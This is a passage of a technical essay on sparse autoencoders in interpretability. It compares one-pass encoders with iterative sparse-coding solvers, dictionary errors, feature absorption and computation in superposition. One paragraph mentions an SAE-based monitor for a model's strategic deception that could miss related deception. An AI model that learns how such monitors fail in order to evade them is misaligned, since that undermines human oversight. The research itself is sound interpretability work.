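On the axis dictionary, the encoder already returns the solver's code for every activation, so replacing only the encoder with the solver changes nothing. With the true dictionary, however, the same kind of encoder gets the coefficients wrong. A solver's failure to help on a bad dictionary is therefore little evidence of how the encoder would do on a good one. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since inference-time optimisation helped much more with the true dictionary than with the SAE's own.

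### Withheld combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most detailed version of the test. They built artificial activations from between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions, usually with 10 active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. In the training data, the first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, but in one test set it occurred only with features from the second half. They measured how well each method recovered the codes and how well a classifier using its output predicted whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. A classifier that had learned to rely on the features that occurred with the first one in training would fail on the new combinations.

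FISTA with the true dictionary did well at every size. Its MCC with the true codes was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on withheld ones, and the classifier's accuracy on withheld combinations was about 97%. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, so the other methods failed because of the dictionary, the inference or both.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder in one version of their paper and the dictionary in the other. In the conference proceedings abstract, they attribute the failures of SAEs to amortisation and report that a solver substantially improves results on withheld combinations, even when it uses an SAE's dictionary. In the full text, they conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor and that a solver using the same dictionary does not close the gap, though they still describe the encoder as the bottleneck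 in some passages.

Several of the experiments cannot show whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault, because they compare whole SAEs with whole sparse coding systems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, sparse coding's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and the JumpReLU SAE fell below 0.1. Giving the SAEs more dimensions did not bring them close to sparse coding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe these differences as an amortisation gap, but the systems differed in their dictionaries as well as their inference.

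The direct test keeps each trained SAE's dictionary and uses FISTA to compute the codes. This gave an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, about the same as with the SAE encoders. Sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95, except at large sizes. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code instead of zero made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. At 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions they matched best. Correcting the lengths of the learned directions did not help.

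This comparison initially put the solver at a disadvantage, because FISTA ran with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, while the SAEs had trained with 0.0001. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried a range of penalties at 5,000 features, FISTA on the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries reached an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoders and 0.95 for FISTA with the true dictionary. Replacing the encoder closed 0.15 of the 0.70 gap, or about a fifth, and replacing the dictionary closed the rest. At this size, the data support the full text's emphasis on the dictionary.

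The encoder, rather than the dictionary, caused most of the TopK SAE's poor performance at 100 features. The dictionary was good, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions, and FISTA on that dictionary had an MCC of 0.87 on withheld combinations. The SAE's own codes scored no more than about 0.45 in the experiment on training data, even on familiar combinations. Only about half of the features its encoder selected were truly active. The dictionary's quality at larger sizes is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, its directions were far from the true ones at 5,000 features, but a figure caption gives a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size.

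The ReLU and JumpReLU results are weaker evidence about SAEs in general because these SAEs were hardly sparse. With 100 features, 10 of them truly active, both activated about 90% of the dictionary. As in Conjecture's early experiments, some of the damage to these dictionaries may come from too weak a sparsity penalty.

Support scores can also mislead when the dictionary is bad. If a learned direction resembles no true feature, there is no correct time for it to be active, so even a perfect solver would score badly. At 5,000 features, the ReLU encoder activated about 120, of which fewer than 1% matched truly active ones. TopK activated the correct number, 10, but only 3% of its selections were right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat this as an encoder failure, but a bad dictionary could also produce such low scores.

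Their smallest experiment gives clearer evidence against the encoder. It has three features in two dimensions, and the first and third features never occur together in the training data. Sparse coding recovered this new pair, but an SAE failed on it even when trained on the true codes. An encoder with an extra hidden layer of 256 units was almost perfect on the training pairs, but it assigned every activation from the new pair to a combination from training. A more flexible encoder can thus reduce the amortisation gap on familiar data without learning a general inference procedure. A solver with a fixed dictionary does not depend on which combinations occurred in training.

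Sparse coding also had trouble as the number of features grew. With up to 500 features, a classifier on its codes was right about 92% of the time on withheld combinations, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the activations. At 10,000 features, sparse coding's MCC was only about 0.3. It scored about equally badly on familiar and withheld combinations, which suggests that the fault was in the dictionary rather than the inference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main open problem is learning dictionaries at scale.

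A shortage of data may explain much of this collapse. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training activations. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature occurred in about five activations. In the experiment with 100 features, the MCC was 0.5 with 100 activations, when each feature occurred about ten times, and 0.98 with 1,000 activations, when each occurred about a hundred times. The result at 10,000 features does not show how well sparse coding would do with enough data.

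### Solvers on language-model dictionaries

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so experiments on language models can change the inference method but can't substitute the correct dictionary. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained SAEs with different sparsity penalties on a one-layer model, then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit. They scored the results by loss recovered, which measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

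Gradient pursuit recovered more of the loss than the encoders did at the same L0. Some of this gain could have come from correcting shrinkage, so the team also kept the features to which the encoder gave the largest coefficients and refitted those coefficients. Gradient pursuit still did better, which means that it also chose features that reconstructed the activations better. It did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so its performance depended on what the SAE had learned.

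The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. It outperformed dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit was limited to far fewer than 99 features. The sparsity that makes codes easiest to read may therefore not be the best for learning the dictionary.

For one feature the team examined closely, the encoder and gradient pursuit agreed well on strong activations, but their values for weak activations were barely correlated. Interference could explain this, since an error of a given size matters more to a weak coefficient than to a strong one. Gradient pursuit might then be correcting false weak activations from the encoder. But it might also be using weak features to fit details of the activation that are unrelated to what those features mean. The team looked at some examples by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not run a systematic blind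 comparison.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the swap on much larger SAEs and estimated how much of their error the encoder causes. They first split the reconstruction error into two parts,

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r .$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, with no constant term. The linear error $Bx$ is the part it predicts, and the nonlinear error $r$ is the rest. Shrinkage contributes to the linear error, because a reconstruction that is always 10% too short leaves an error proportional to $x$. Features that the dictionary has not yet learned also contribute to the linear error if a linear map can recover them from the activation.

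"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tested SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features and an L0 near 60 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Larger dictionaries reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the variance in the activations. Gradient pursuit, run with the same number of active features per token as the encoder, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but lowered the nonlinear error only to 11.7%. The paper calls this half-percentage-point drop in nonlinear error the encoder error.

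This definition of the encoder's share is narrow because it excludes any linear error that gradient pursuit removed, which the encoder also caused. The curves that Engels and colleagues fitted suggest that, as dictionaries grow without limit, the total unexplained variance would level off at 18.6% with the encoders and 13.6% with gradient pursuit. By that measure the encoder's share would be five percentage points, although this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested. Gradient pursuit is also greedy, so a better solver might reduce the error further.

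Some of the remaining nonlinear error may come from structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot describe, in which case neither a better encoder nor a better dictionary would remove it. Engels and colleagues split the error from one existing SAE into linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and an automated test rated its features as about five percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn.

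### Why a better fit need not give truer features

The findings are compatible because they concern different things. A solver on a fixed dictionary looks for a more accurate reconstruction with few coefficients, and it can often find one even if every direction in the dictionary is wrong.

Suppose that an SAE has learned the three directions of the triangle but rotated by 30 degrees, so that they lie at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. If only the first true feature is active, $x = (1, 0)$. The dot products with the rotated directions are 0.87, $-0.87$ and 0, so the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x)$ returns $(0.87, 0, 0)$ with a squared error of 0.25. A solver finds

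$$1.15\,(0.87,\, 0.5) + 0.58\,(0,\, -1) = (1, 0),$$

which removes the error entirely, up to rounding. But the new code represents one true feature as two false ones. By its reconstruction error the solver has fixed the encoder's mistake, yet the code is no closer to the truth.

Loss recovered has the same weakness. It tests whether a reconstruction keeps the information that the rest of the model uses, but a perfect reconstruction gives the model the same input whichever directions it is built from. The gains Google DeepMind found are good evidence that one-pass encoders make poor use of their dictionaries, but they don't show that the resulting codes identify the right features. In the artificial experiments at 5,000 features, most of the dictionary's directions were wrong, so better inference could improve the MCC only a little.

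How much the encoder is at fault also depends on how good the dictionary is. The TopK SAE at 100 features had nearly the right directions, and using a solver roughly doubled its score. If language-model dictionaries are closer to that case, their encoders may lose more than the results at 5,000 features suggest. When the true features are unknown, loss recovered and unexplained variance are not enough to determine which case applies.

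### How the encoder shapes the dictionary

An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so freezing the dictionary afterward does not make it independent of the encoder. Each dictionary update depends on the encoder's codes, so if the encoder activates the wrong features, the dictionary learns from the wrong examples.

A weak encoder can even make the true dictionary look worse than a false one. Suppose half of the activations from the triangle contain one feature and half contain two, all at strength 1, and training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty for each active feature. A solver can reconstruct every activation perfectly with either the three true directions or the four axis directions. The true dictionary needs 1.5 active features per activation on average and the axis dictionary needs 1.67, so the true dictionary has the lower penalty.

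With the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x)$, the axis dictionary still has no error, but the true dictionary has an error of 0.25 on every pair, or 0.125 on average. The axis dictionary is now better unless the penalty exceeds 0.75 per active feature. Training could find a better encoder for the true dictionary, but no one-pass encoder can return all the exact codes. The encoder's limits have made the wrong directions score better, and applying a solver after training would not show that the encoder was the cause.

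Barin-Pacela and colleagues have some evidence that better inference during training repairs such damage. They continued training the dictionary of the TopK SAE at 100 features by sparse coding, using FISTA to find the codes. Its MCC on withheld combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates. Starting from a random dictionary, with an MCC of 0.30, sparse coding needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries were also useful starting points, and all the SAE dictionaries ended at about the same score as the random one. At 5,000 features, neither the SAE dictionaries nor a random one led to a good dictionary.

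Training can also go wrong when a one-pass encoder could produce the right answer. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the extreme case in which features almost always occur alone. Active features then barely interfere with each other, and the loss becomes a sum of separate reconstruction errors, one per feature. They prove that training can still get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss.

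Their simplest case has two true features and a TopK encoder with $k = 1$. Suppose the features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, equally common and never active together, and the encoder's two rows are currently $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. The first row gives a readout of 0.89 for both features, while the second gives 0.5 and 0.3, so the encoder always selects the first unit. The best dictionary direction for that unit is halfway between the two features, at $(0.89, 0.45)$, and leaves a squared error of 0.2 on each. The second unit is never active, so it receives no gradient. Small changes to either unit do not help, although rows equal to the two features would give zero error.

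This dictionary blends two features because of how the encoder assigned them. Tang and colleagues prove that every such assignment has a local minimum, provided that some encoder can produce it and at least one unit responds to two or more features. The theory also explains why restarting dead units can help. If the second row is reset to $(0.6, 0.8)$, its readout for the second feature is 1, which exceeds 0.89, so the two features can separate.

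Tang and colleagues do not prove how often training ends in these minima, and it is unclear how well their analysis applies when many features are active at once. They also do not show that a solver would avoid the problem. Sparse coding can settle on a poor dictionary too, so the theory shows that joint training can fail, but not that amortisation alone is to blame.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, claim more broadly that amortisation causes several familiar defects of SAEs: dead features, features that fire on too many inputs, feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature among several. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which then fails to fire where it should. Greater sparsity usually made several of these defects worse. When Sun and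 colleagues replaced some or all of the amortised inference with optimisation for each activation, their measures of the defects improved considerably. According to Papernotes' unofficial summary of the paper, these comparisons kept the decoder and used ISTA steps to improve or replace the encoder's codes.

The proposed compromise, LocA-SAE, sorts features into groups according to how widely the activations that trigger them vary in direction. Each group has its own encoder, but all groups share a dictionary. This avoids solving a new problem for each activation, but it relies on the assumption that variation in direction is a good guide to how many meanings a feature mixes.

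Amortisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation for absorption, because the sparsity penalty rewards it even when inference is perfect. Suppose that one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", with orthogonal directions $d_S$ and $d_{\text{snake}}$. The word "snake" activates both at strength 1, so the true code has two coefficients and an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary can replace the second direction with the unit vector

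$$\frac{d_S + d_{\text{snake}}}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

It then represents "snake" with a single coefficient of 1.41 and no loss of accuracy. The general feature for S no longer fires on "snake", even though the word begins with S. Penalizing either the L1 norm or the number of active features would lead a solver to this code, and would also favor learning the merged direction in sparse coding.

On such a dictionary, replacing the encoder with a solver would not bring the general feature back. It could even make the absorption worse, because an encoder whose row for S equals $d_S$ would give that feature a readout of 1 on "snake". The improvement that Sun and colleagues report suggests that some of the absorption they measured came from encoder errors, but it does not rule out that the penalty also contributed.

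Consistent with that contribution, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that first-letter features were absorbed at higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. It tested SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma 2. The paper suggests that a low L0 causes an SAE to absorb features that would otherwise be active often, such as those for spelling. This may be one reason why the SAE with an L0 of 99 gave Google DeepMind's team the best dictionary. The team suggested training SAEs with more active features than an analyst would want to read, then reducing the number with a solver or by keeping only the largest coefficients.

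## The argument for an encoder that reads as the network does

Bricken and colleagues describe the sparse autoencoder as a weak dictionary-learning algorithm, but they preferred it to classical methods partly because it can process billions of activations efficiently.

This reason is practical, and better algorithms could remove it. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, its solver-based method BeFOND, with 524,000 features, needed about 6 million training tokens to match a set of published JumpReLU SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens at detecting concepts with few features. BeFOND does more computation per token and the comparison covers only one test, but the result suggests that billions of tokens are not always necessary.

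The other reason was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network cannot access. If so, a more accurate code could describe the network less well, and the amortisation gap would be partly an advantage.

### The premises

Bricken and colleagues make this argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The analyst wants features that the network itself can use.
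2. The network's components take in an activation through linear readouts, each followed by a simple nonlinearity.
3. A solver can return features that no such readout obtains.
4. A one-pass encoder has about the same power as one MLP layer of the network, so it cannot return those features.

It would follow that the features a one-pass encoder finds are likelier to be the network's own.

Whether usable features are enough depends on the analyst's purpose. Any method that extracts a piece of information can show whether an activation contains it, but predicting what the network will do requires the variables that drive its behaviour. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives an example. Suppose that an SAE has a direction for strategic deception, but the model's own features in those cases concern power dynamics, among other things.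 A monitor based on the SAE's direction could miss other deception that arises from the same power-dynamics features, so a monitor based on the model's own features would generalise better.

### What a single readout can miss

It is easy to show that a solver can find features that no single readout obtains. Take the three directions at 120 degrees and two activations that both contain a weak first feature:

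$$x = 0.3\,d_1 + d_2, \qquad x' = 0.3\,d_1 + d_3 .$$

Because the three directions sum to zero, the point halfway between them is

$$0.3\,d_1 + \tfrac12(d_2 + d_3) = -0.2\,d_1 = 0.2\,d_2 + 0.2\,d_3 ,$$

and its sparsest code does not contain the first feature. If a linear readout is above some threshold at two points, it is also above the threshold halfway between them. No readout with a threshold can therefore detect the first feature in both activations and report it absent at the midpoint. A solver with a small penalty gets all three cases right.

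*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it, and in non-linear superposition if recovery requires a non-linear decoder. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) mention a recent proposal that makes linear recovery part of the definition of a feature, requiring that a linear function of the activation give a concept's intensity up to a small error. Under that definition, a feature that only a solver can find does not count as linearly represented.

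Bricken and colleagues give a different argument, that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and a neural network certainly isn't solving an NP-hard problem. This is weak support, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and L1 solvers efficiently recover codes that are sparse enough. A network could also carry out the individual steps, since an ISTA iteration is much like a network layer, and many language models have more layers than the 10 to 20 steps that learned versions of ISTA need.

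Layer width is a better reason to doubt that a network carries out full sparse inference. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, while some SAEs trained on it have 131,072 features. ISTA would require one neuron per coefficient, so no layer is wide enough to hold the whole code this way. A layer could still correct the readouts of a few features for which interference matters most.

### What several layers can read

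The claim that components read activations through simple readouts is true of a single MLP neuron, but less true of the network as a whole. One extra layer is enough to recover the weak feature in the example. For $x = 0.3\,d_1 + d_2$, the dot products with the triangle's three directions are $-0.2$, $0.85$ and $-0.65$. A hidden layer can correct the first by adding a third of the difference between the other two. This adds 0.5 and restores the true value of 0.3. One MLP layer can compute the corrected sum, and the ReLU in the next MLP layer sets it to zero when the feature is absent.

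O'Neill and colleagues call the restriction to one-pass encoders "overly restrictive", since a transformer's representations emerge from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. But Bricken and colleagues are concerned with what the network can extract from an activation, and the next component can read an activation only crudely even when a long computation produced it.

The number of layers still to come matters more, because the many layers after an early activation can together compute far more than one readout. But if the network takes two more layers to recover a feature, the feature should be linearly readable by then, and a one-pass encoder trained on that later layer could find it. The argument for one-pass encoders is therefore more convincing when an analyst trains one at every layer and treats each as a description of what the next component can read.

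Attention does not fit the description so neatly. An attention head decides how much information to move from one position to another by comparing their activations $x_s$ and $x_t$. Its score is, up to scaling,

$$x_s^\top Q\, x_t ,$$

where the matrix $Q$ is fixed. For a given $x_t$, this is a linear readout of $x_s$ with the vector $Qx_t$, so the vector that reads one position depends on what the other position contains. On the triangle, a head could read $x_s$ along $(1, 0.58)$ when it compares it with one position and along $(1, -0.58)$ when it compares it with another. A solver switches between the same vectors to correct for interference, although it switches according to the other features in $x_s$ itself. Some MLP layers depart from the simple form too. In Llama and Gemma models, each unit multiplies two readouts of the same activation, one of them after a nonlinearity.

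An SAE and an MLP layer are also only partly similar. Both consist of a linear map, a nonlinearity and another linear map, but the SAE's code is its hidden layer, so each coefficient corresponds to one neuron rather than to something the whole MLP layer computes. The SAE also has many more hidden units, up to 256 for every neuron in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. A one-pass encoder may be no more powerful than a neuron for any one feature, but it can compute many readouts that no component of the network computes.

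Some researchers doubt that limiting the encoder is worthwhile. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, so it can find features that are only nonlinearly accessible. It reports that these features are highly meaningful and reveal structure shared between different types of data. That is a good reason to look for them, but a feature can be meaningful to a person because it matches something in the data, even if the network doesn't use it.

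### Written, readable and used

There are three different claims one can make about a feature in a network:

- The network *writes* a feature if its earlier components add the feature's direction to the activation.
- The feature is *readable* if some specified kind of readout can obtain it from the activation.
- The network *uses* the feature if later components respond to it, so that changing it changes what the network does.

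Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a claim to have recovered a feature must state the readout procedure. The weak feature on the triangle can be read with a solver but not by thresholding one linear readout.

The argument for one-pass encoders relies on the assumption that the network uses the features it can read. At best, a weak encoder rules out some features that the network cannot read, and it may still extract features that the network could read but never does.

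A thought experiment from an online forum illustrates how large this gap could be. A model receives requests such as "draw me a giraffe". Its first thirty layers compute fifty numbers that describe what to draw, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers alone, and no component in them represents a giraffe as such. If someone set the numbers to values that fit a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

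An SAE trained on those later layers, with requests for many different animals, might still find a feature for giraffes, because one coefficient for "giraffe" is sparser than fifty for its attributes. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These features would be interpretable and fire on the right inputs, even though the model computes with attributes such as furriness and tail length. A solver also optimizes for sparse codes, so using one instead of a one-pass encoder would not avoid this problem.

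A reply in the same discussion argues that language models differ from the drawing model. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, but roughly one at a time, so even variables that are all active together within one task are sparse over the full range of inputs. The dictionary also has to cover every task, so when its size is limited, it may do better to use fifty features for attributes that many animals share than a thousand for individual animals. This makes the problem less likely in a language model with a modest dictionary, but it becomes more likely again as the dictionary grows.

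In another test from the discussion, researchers trained SAEs on the MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and again after replacing the model's weights with random ones. On the random network, the most interesting features fired on a single token such as "man", and most of the others had no obvious pattern. Features from the trained network looked much better. SAEs therefore find some structure that comes from the network's training and not only from the text, though the test does not show that the network uses those features.

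An ordinary SAE is trained without information about what later layers do. The encoder learns weights that help to reconstruct the activation with few features, while a later neuron learns weights that help to predict the next token. The two sets of weights may be similar if both track the same features, but the SAE's training does not require this. Bricken and colleagues note that their method does not use a feature's downstream effects, which they consider an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check.

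Researchers can also use training to tie features to the network's computation. A transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, so its features must help describe what that layer computes. According to *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), other methods train the dictionary for its effect on the rest of the model instead of for reconstruction. These methods address the worry that the network can't use some features, and they do so more directly than a weak encoder does.

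### The case where the two codes disagree

When the first two features of the triangle are both active at strength 1, $x = d_1 + d_2$. Sparse coding gives the first feature a coefficient of 1, apart from shrinkage, while the simple encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x)$ gives it 0.5. A later neuron with weights $d_1$ also receives 0.5, so the encoder seems to describe the network better.

But that depends on the neuron. Every neuron below receives exactly 1 when the first feature is active alone:

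| Neuron's weights | From $d_1$ | From $d_2$ | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\, 0)$ | 1 | $-0.5$ | 0.5 |
| $(1,\, 0.58)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,\, -0.58)$ | 1 | $-1$ | 0 |

The network wrote the first feature with strength 1 in every row. How much a neuron receives depends on its weights, so neurons in the same layer can receive different amounts. The value 1 is how much of $d_1$ went into the activation, and 0.5 is how much a neuron with weights $d_1$ receives.

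The encoder's 0.5 matches the first neuron only because the encoder's row equals the neuron's weights. It is an incorrect measure of what the activation contains. The encoder's code $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ reconstructs only half of $x$, and the first neuron would receive 0.25 from that reconstruction.

The exact code, in contrast, predicts the input of every neuron. For any weight vector $w$,

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

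so an analyst who knows the true directions and coefficients can work out each total in the table and see which features contributed to it. Sparse coding separates the first neuron's 0.5 into 1 from the feature it responds to and $-0.5$ from interference, and the encoder's coefficient gives only the total. If the dictionary is right, the solver is not too strong here. The worry applies to directions that the network never wrote, or that it wrote but cannot put to use.

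One-pass encoders can make the same mistakes as the network, which is a point in their favour. Suppose the dictionary is $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation contains only the third feature, at strength 1. A neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ receives 0.6, just as it would if only the first feature were present, at strength 0.6. If the network's behaviour depends on that neuron, the network will act as though the first feature were present. An encoder with the same row also outputs 0.6, which is wrong about what the activation contains but a good guide to what the network will do. The solver correctly gives the first feature a value of zero, but an analyst who looks only at the list of active features then can't explain the neuron's response without calculating the overlap between its weights and the third feature.

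### Computing with overlapping features

A network does not have to recover a feature's coefficient in order to use it. Suppose that it needs to know whether the first two features of the triangle are both present, and that features are either off or on at strength 1, with at most two on. A neuron with weights $-d_3$ receives 0.5 if only one of them is on, 1 if both are, and at most 0 otherwise. The neuron

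$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-d_3 \cdot x - 0.75)$$

therefore fires only when both are on. It responds correctly to the first feature in combination with the second, but it never computes a separate coefficient for either. Neither 1 nor 0.5 describes how this neuron uses the first feature.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) distinguish representing features in superposition from computing with them, and note that earlier work had concentrated on representation. Shi and colleagues explain the difference with the same logical operation, AND. A layer can preserve the values of many on-off features without computing which pairs are on together.

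In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a one-layer MLP that computes, up to a small error, whether both features in each pair of $m$ features are on. It needs only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the input features are themselves in superposition. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, while $m^{2/3}$ is 100. The logarithmic factors can be large at that size, but they matter less as $m$ grows.

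This is a problem for the idea that an encoder's rows resemble the way the network reads. When $m$ is large enough, the layer has fewer neurons than input features, so it cannot have a separate neuron for each feature, but it still uses all the features. An SAE encoder has one row per feature by design, and most of its rows would match no neuron in such a layer.

Interference in one layer's outputs carries into the next layer's input, so errors could build up with depth. Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers to prevent this. A fully connected network of width $d$ can then emulate a sparse logical circuit with a width of about $d^{1.5}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and a depth of any polynomial in $d$.

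A small example shows how a nonlinearity can clean up interference. For on-off features on the triangle with at most two active, the readout $z = d_1 \cdot x$ is 1 or 0.5 when the first feature is on, and 0 or less when it is off. Two neurons can compute

$$2\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5)\big],$$

which is 1 whenever $z$ is at least 0.5 and 0 whenever $z$ is at most 0. In the disputed case $x = d_1 + d_2$, the network has written 1, each of the two neurons has read along $d_1$ and found 0.5, and their combined output restores the 1. An encoder that copied only the readout would miss the correction. This works because the strengths are fixed. For the weak feature in $0.3\,d_1 + d_2$, the readout is $-0.2$ and the output is zero.

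Training also steers a network away from situations that require much correction. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between features A and B. Alternating interference occurs when B is on and A is off, so a component that reads A must distinguish weak responses from strong ones. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are on. A nonlinearity handles alternating interference easily. Elhage and colleagues show that a ReLU removes it without adding to the loss if only one feature is active and the overlap is negative. In toy models, networks learn representations with a lot of alternating interference but little simultaneous interference, because features that occur together don't overlap strongly.

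If features are independent and each is on with probability $p$, any two are on together with probability $p^2$. With $p = 0.01$, when the first feature of the triangle is on, at least one of the other two is also on about 2% of the time. The encoder and the solver give the same result in the other 98% of cases. In a large model, though, many features are active at once, and their small overlaps add up even if no pair overlaps strongly.

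These results are the best support for one-pass encoders. A network gains nothing from writing a feature that its later layers cannot read, so training should favour directions that fairly simple readouts can recover. A feature that only a solver can find may therefore be an artifact of the dictionary. But the results come from toy models and from hand-built constructions, which show what is possible but not what training finds. Sharkey and colleagues also note that researchers have studied how networks compute in superposition much less than how they represent features in it.

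### Fixed reading vectors in circuit analysis

A one-pass encoder gives each feature one fixed reading vector, which makes it easier to trace what causes the feature to fire. This practical advantage holds whether or not the encoder resembles the network.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The activation at some point in the stream is therefore a sum $x = u_1 + u_2 + \dots$ of contributions from earlier components. If $w_i$ is the encoder's row for a feature and the constant $c_i$ collects the effect of the biases, the feature's pre-activation is

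$$p_i = w_i \cdot u_1 + w_i \cdot u_2 + \dots + c_i .$$

An analyst can read off how much each component raised or lowered the dot product with $w_i$. Because $w_i$ is the same for every input, its overlap with a direction that an earlier component writes is fixed, and the analyst can calculate it from the weights without running the model.

Sparse coding has no such number, because the reading vector changes with the support. On the triangle, suppose an earlier component adds a small amount along $(0, 1)$, too small to change which features are active. This addition raises the first coefficient by 0.58 per unit if the second feature is also active, and lowers it by the same amount if the third is active instead. An analyst can calculate the effect for a single input by holding the support fixed, but the result may not apply to the next input.

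*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats each feature as a pair of fixed vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. It compares the encoder vector with the vectors that represent input tokens to predict which tokens activate the feature, and uses the decoder vector to predict which output tokens the feature promotes. It then tests these predictions by changing only that feature's contribution.

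The advantage is limited to explaining what activates a feature. To find how a feature affects a later component, an analyst can multiply the feature's dictionary direction $d_i$ by that component's weights, which requires no encoder and works equally well for a dictionary from sparse coding. On the input side, the encoder's row belongs to the SAE and not to the network, so the analysis explains why the SAE activates a feature. Whether it also explains the network depends on how well that activation matches something the network uses.

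### An experiment that could decide

Researchers can test the argument by finding activations on which the encoder and a solver disagree, intervening on the disputed features, and checking which code better predicts the network's behaviour. Both codes should use the same dictionary, since otherwise a difference could come from the directions. For example, BeFOND scored higher than one-pass SAEs on interventions, which shows that features learned with a solver can be useful for controlling a model, but it also learned its own dictionary, so the higher scores could come from its directions.

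Removing a feature from the activation can distinguish the solver's code from the encoder's, but adding a fixed amount of $d_1$ cannot, because both codes describe that addition in the same way. For $x = d_1 + d_2$, removing the first feature according to the solver's code means subtracting $d_1$, which leaves $d_2$, the activation the network would have had without that feature. According to the encoder's code, it means subtracting $0.5\,d_1$, which leaves half the feature behind. A neuron with weights $(1, 0.58)$ gives 0 after the solver's intervention and 0.5 after the encoder's. A neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ and a ReLU gives 0 after both, so the experimenter also has to measure something for which the two predictions differ.

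Removal tests how much of a feature the network wrote. To test how much of it a later component takes in, the experimenter could first use activations for which the encoder's and solver's codes agree, and plot how the component's output changes with the feature's coefficient. The experimenter could then compare the component's output with and without the feature on activations for which the codes disagree, and see whether the difference fits this response curve at the encoder's coefficient or the solver's. On the triangle, the neuron with weights $(1, 0)$ would give a difference of 0.5, as the encoder's code predicts, and the neuron with weights $(1, 0.58)$ would give 1, as the solver's does.

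The features most relevant to the worry about strong solvers are those that the solver activates and the encoder does not. If removing such a feature changes the network's behaviour in the way the feature's meaning predicts, the network can use something the encoder missed. If removing it has no more effect than removing a random vector of the same length, the solver has probably found something the network does not use, at least for the behaviour being measured.

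Several recent papers explain why such a test has to intervene. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that knowing when a feature is active does not show that it contributes to the model's behaviour. It also examines how similar a feature's effects are when the same intervention is applied in different contexts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that researchers usually look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which coefficients vary with it. The paper compares the effect implied by this association with the effect of setting the feature to zero.

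Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) appear to have published the closest experiment, in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They gave Gemma and Llama models pairs of sentences that call for different continuations, such as "is" and "are". For a fixed group of features, they took the difference between the two sentences' coefficients, used the SAE's dictionary to turn it into a vector, and added that vector to the activations for one sentence. They checked whether the model switched to the other sentence's continuation. They ran this test both with the encoder's coefficients and with coefficients from a least-squares refit that reconstructed the activations at least as well.

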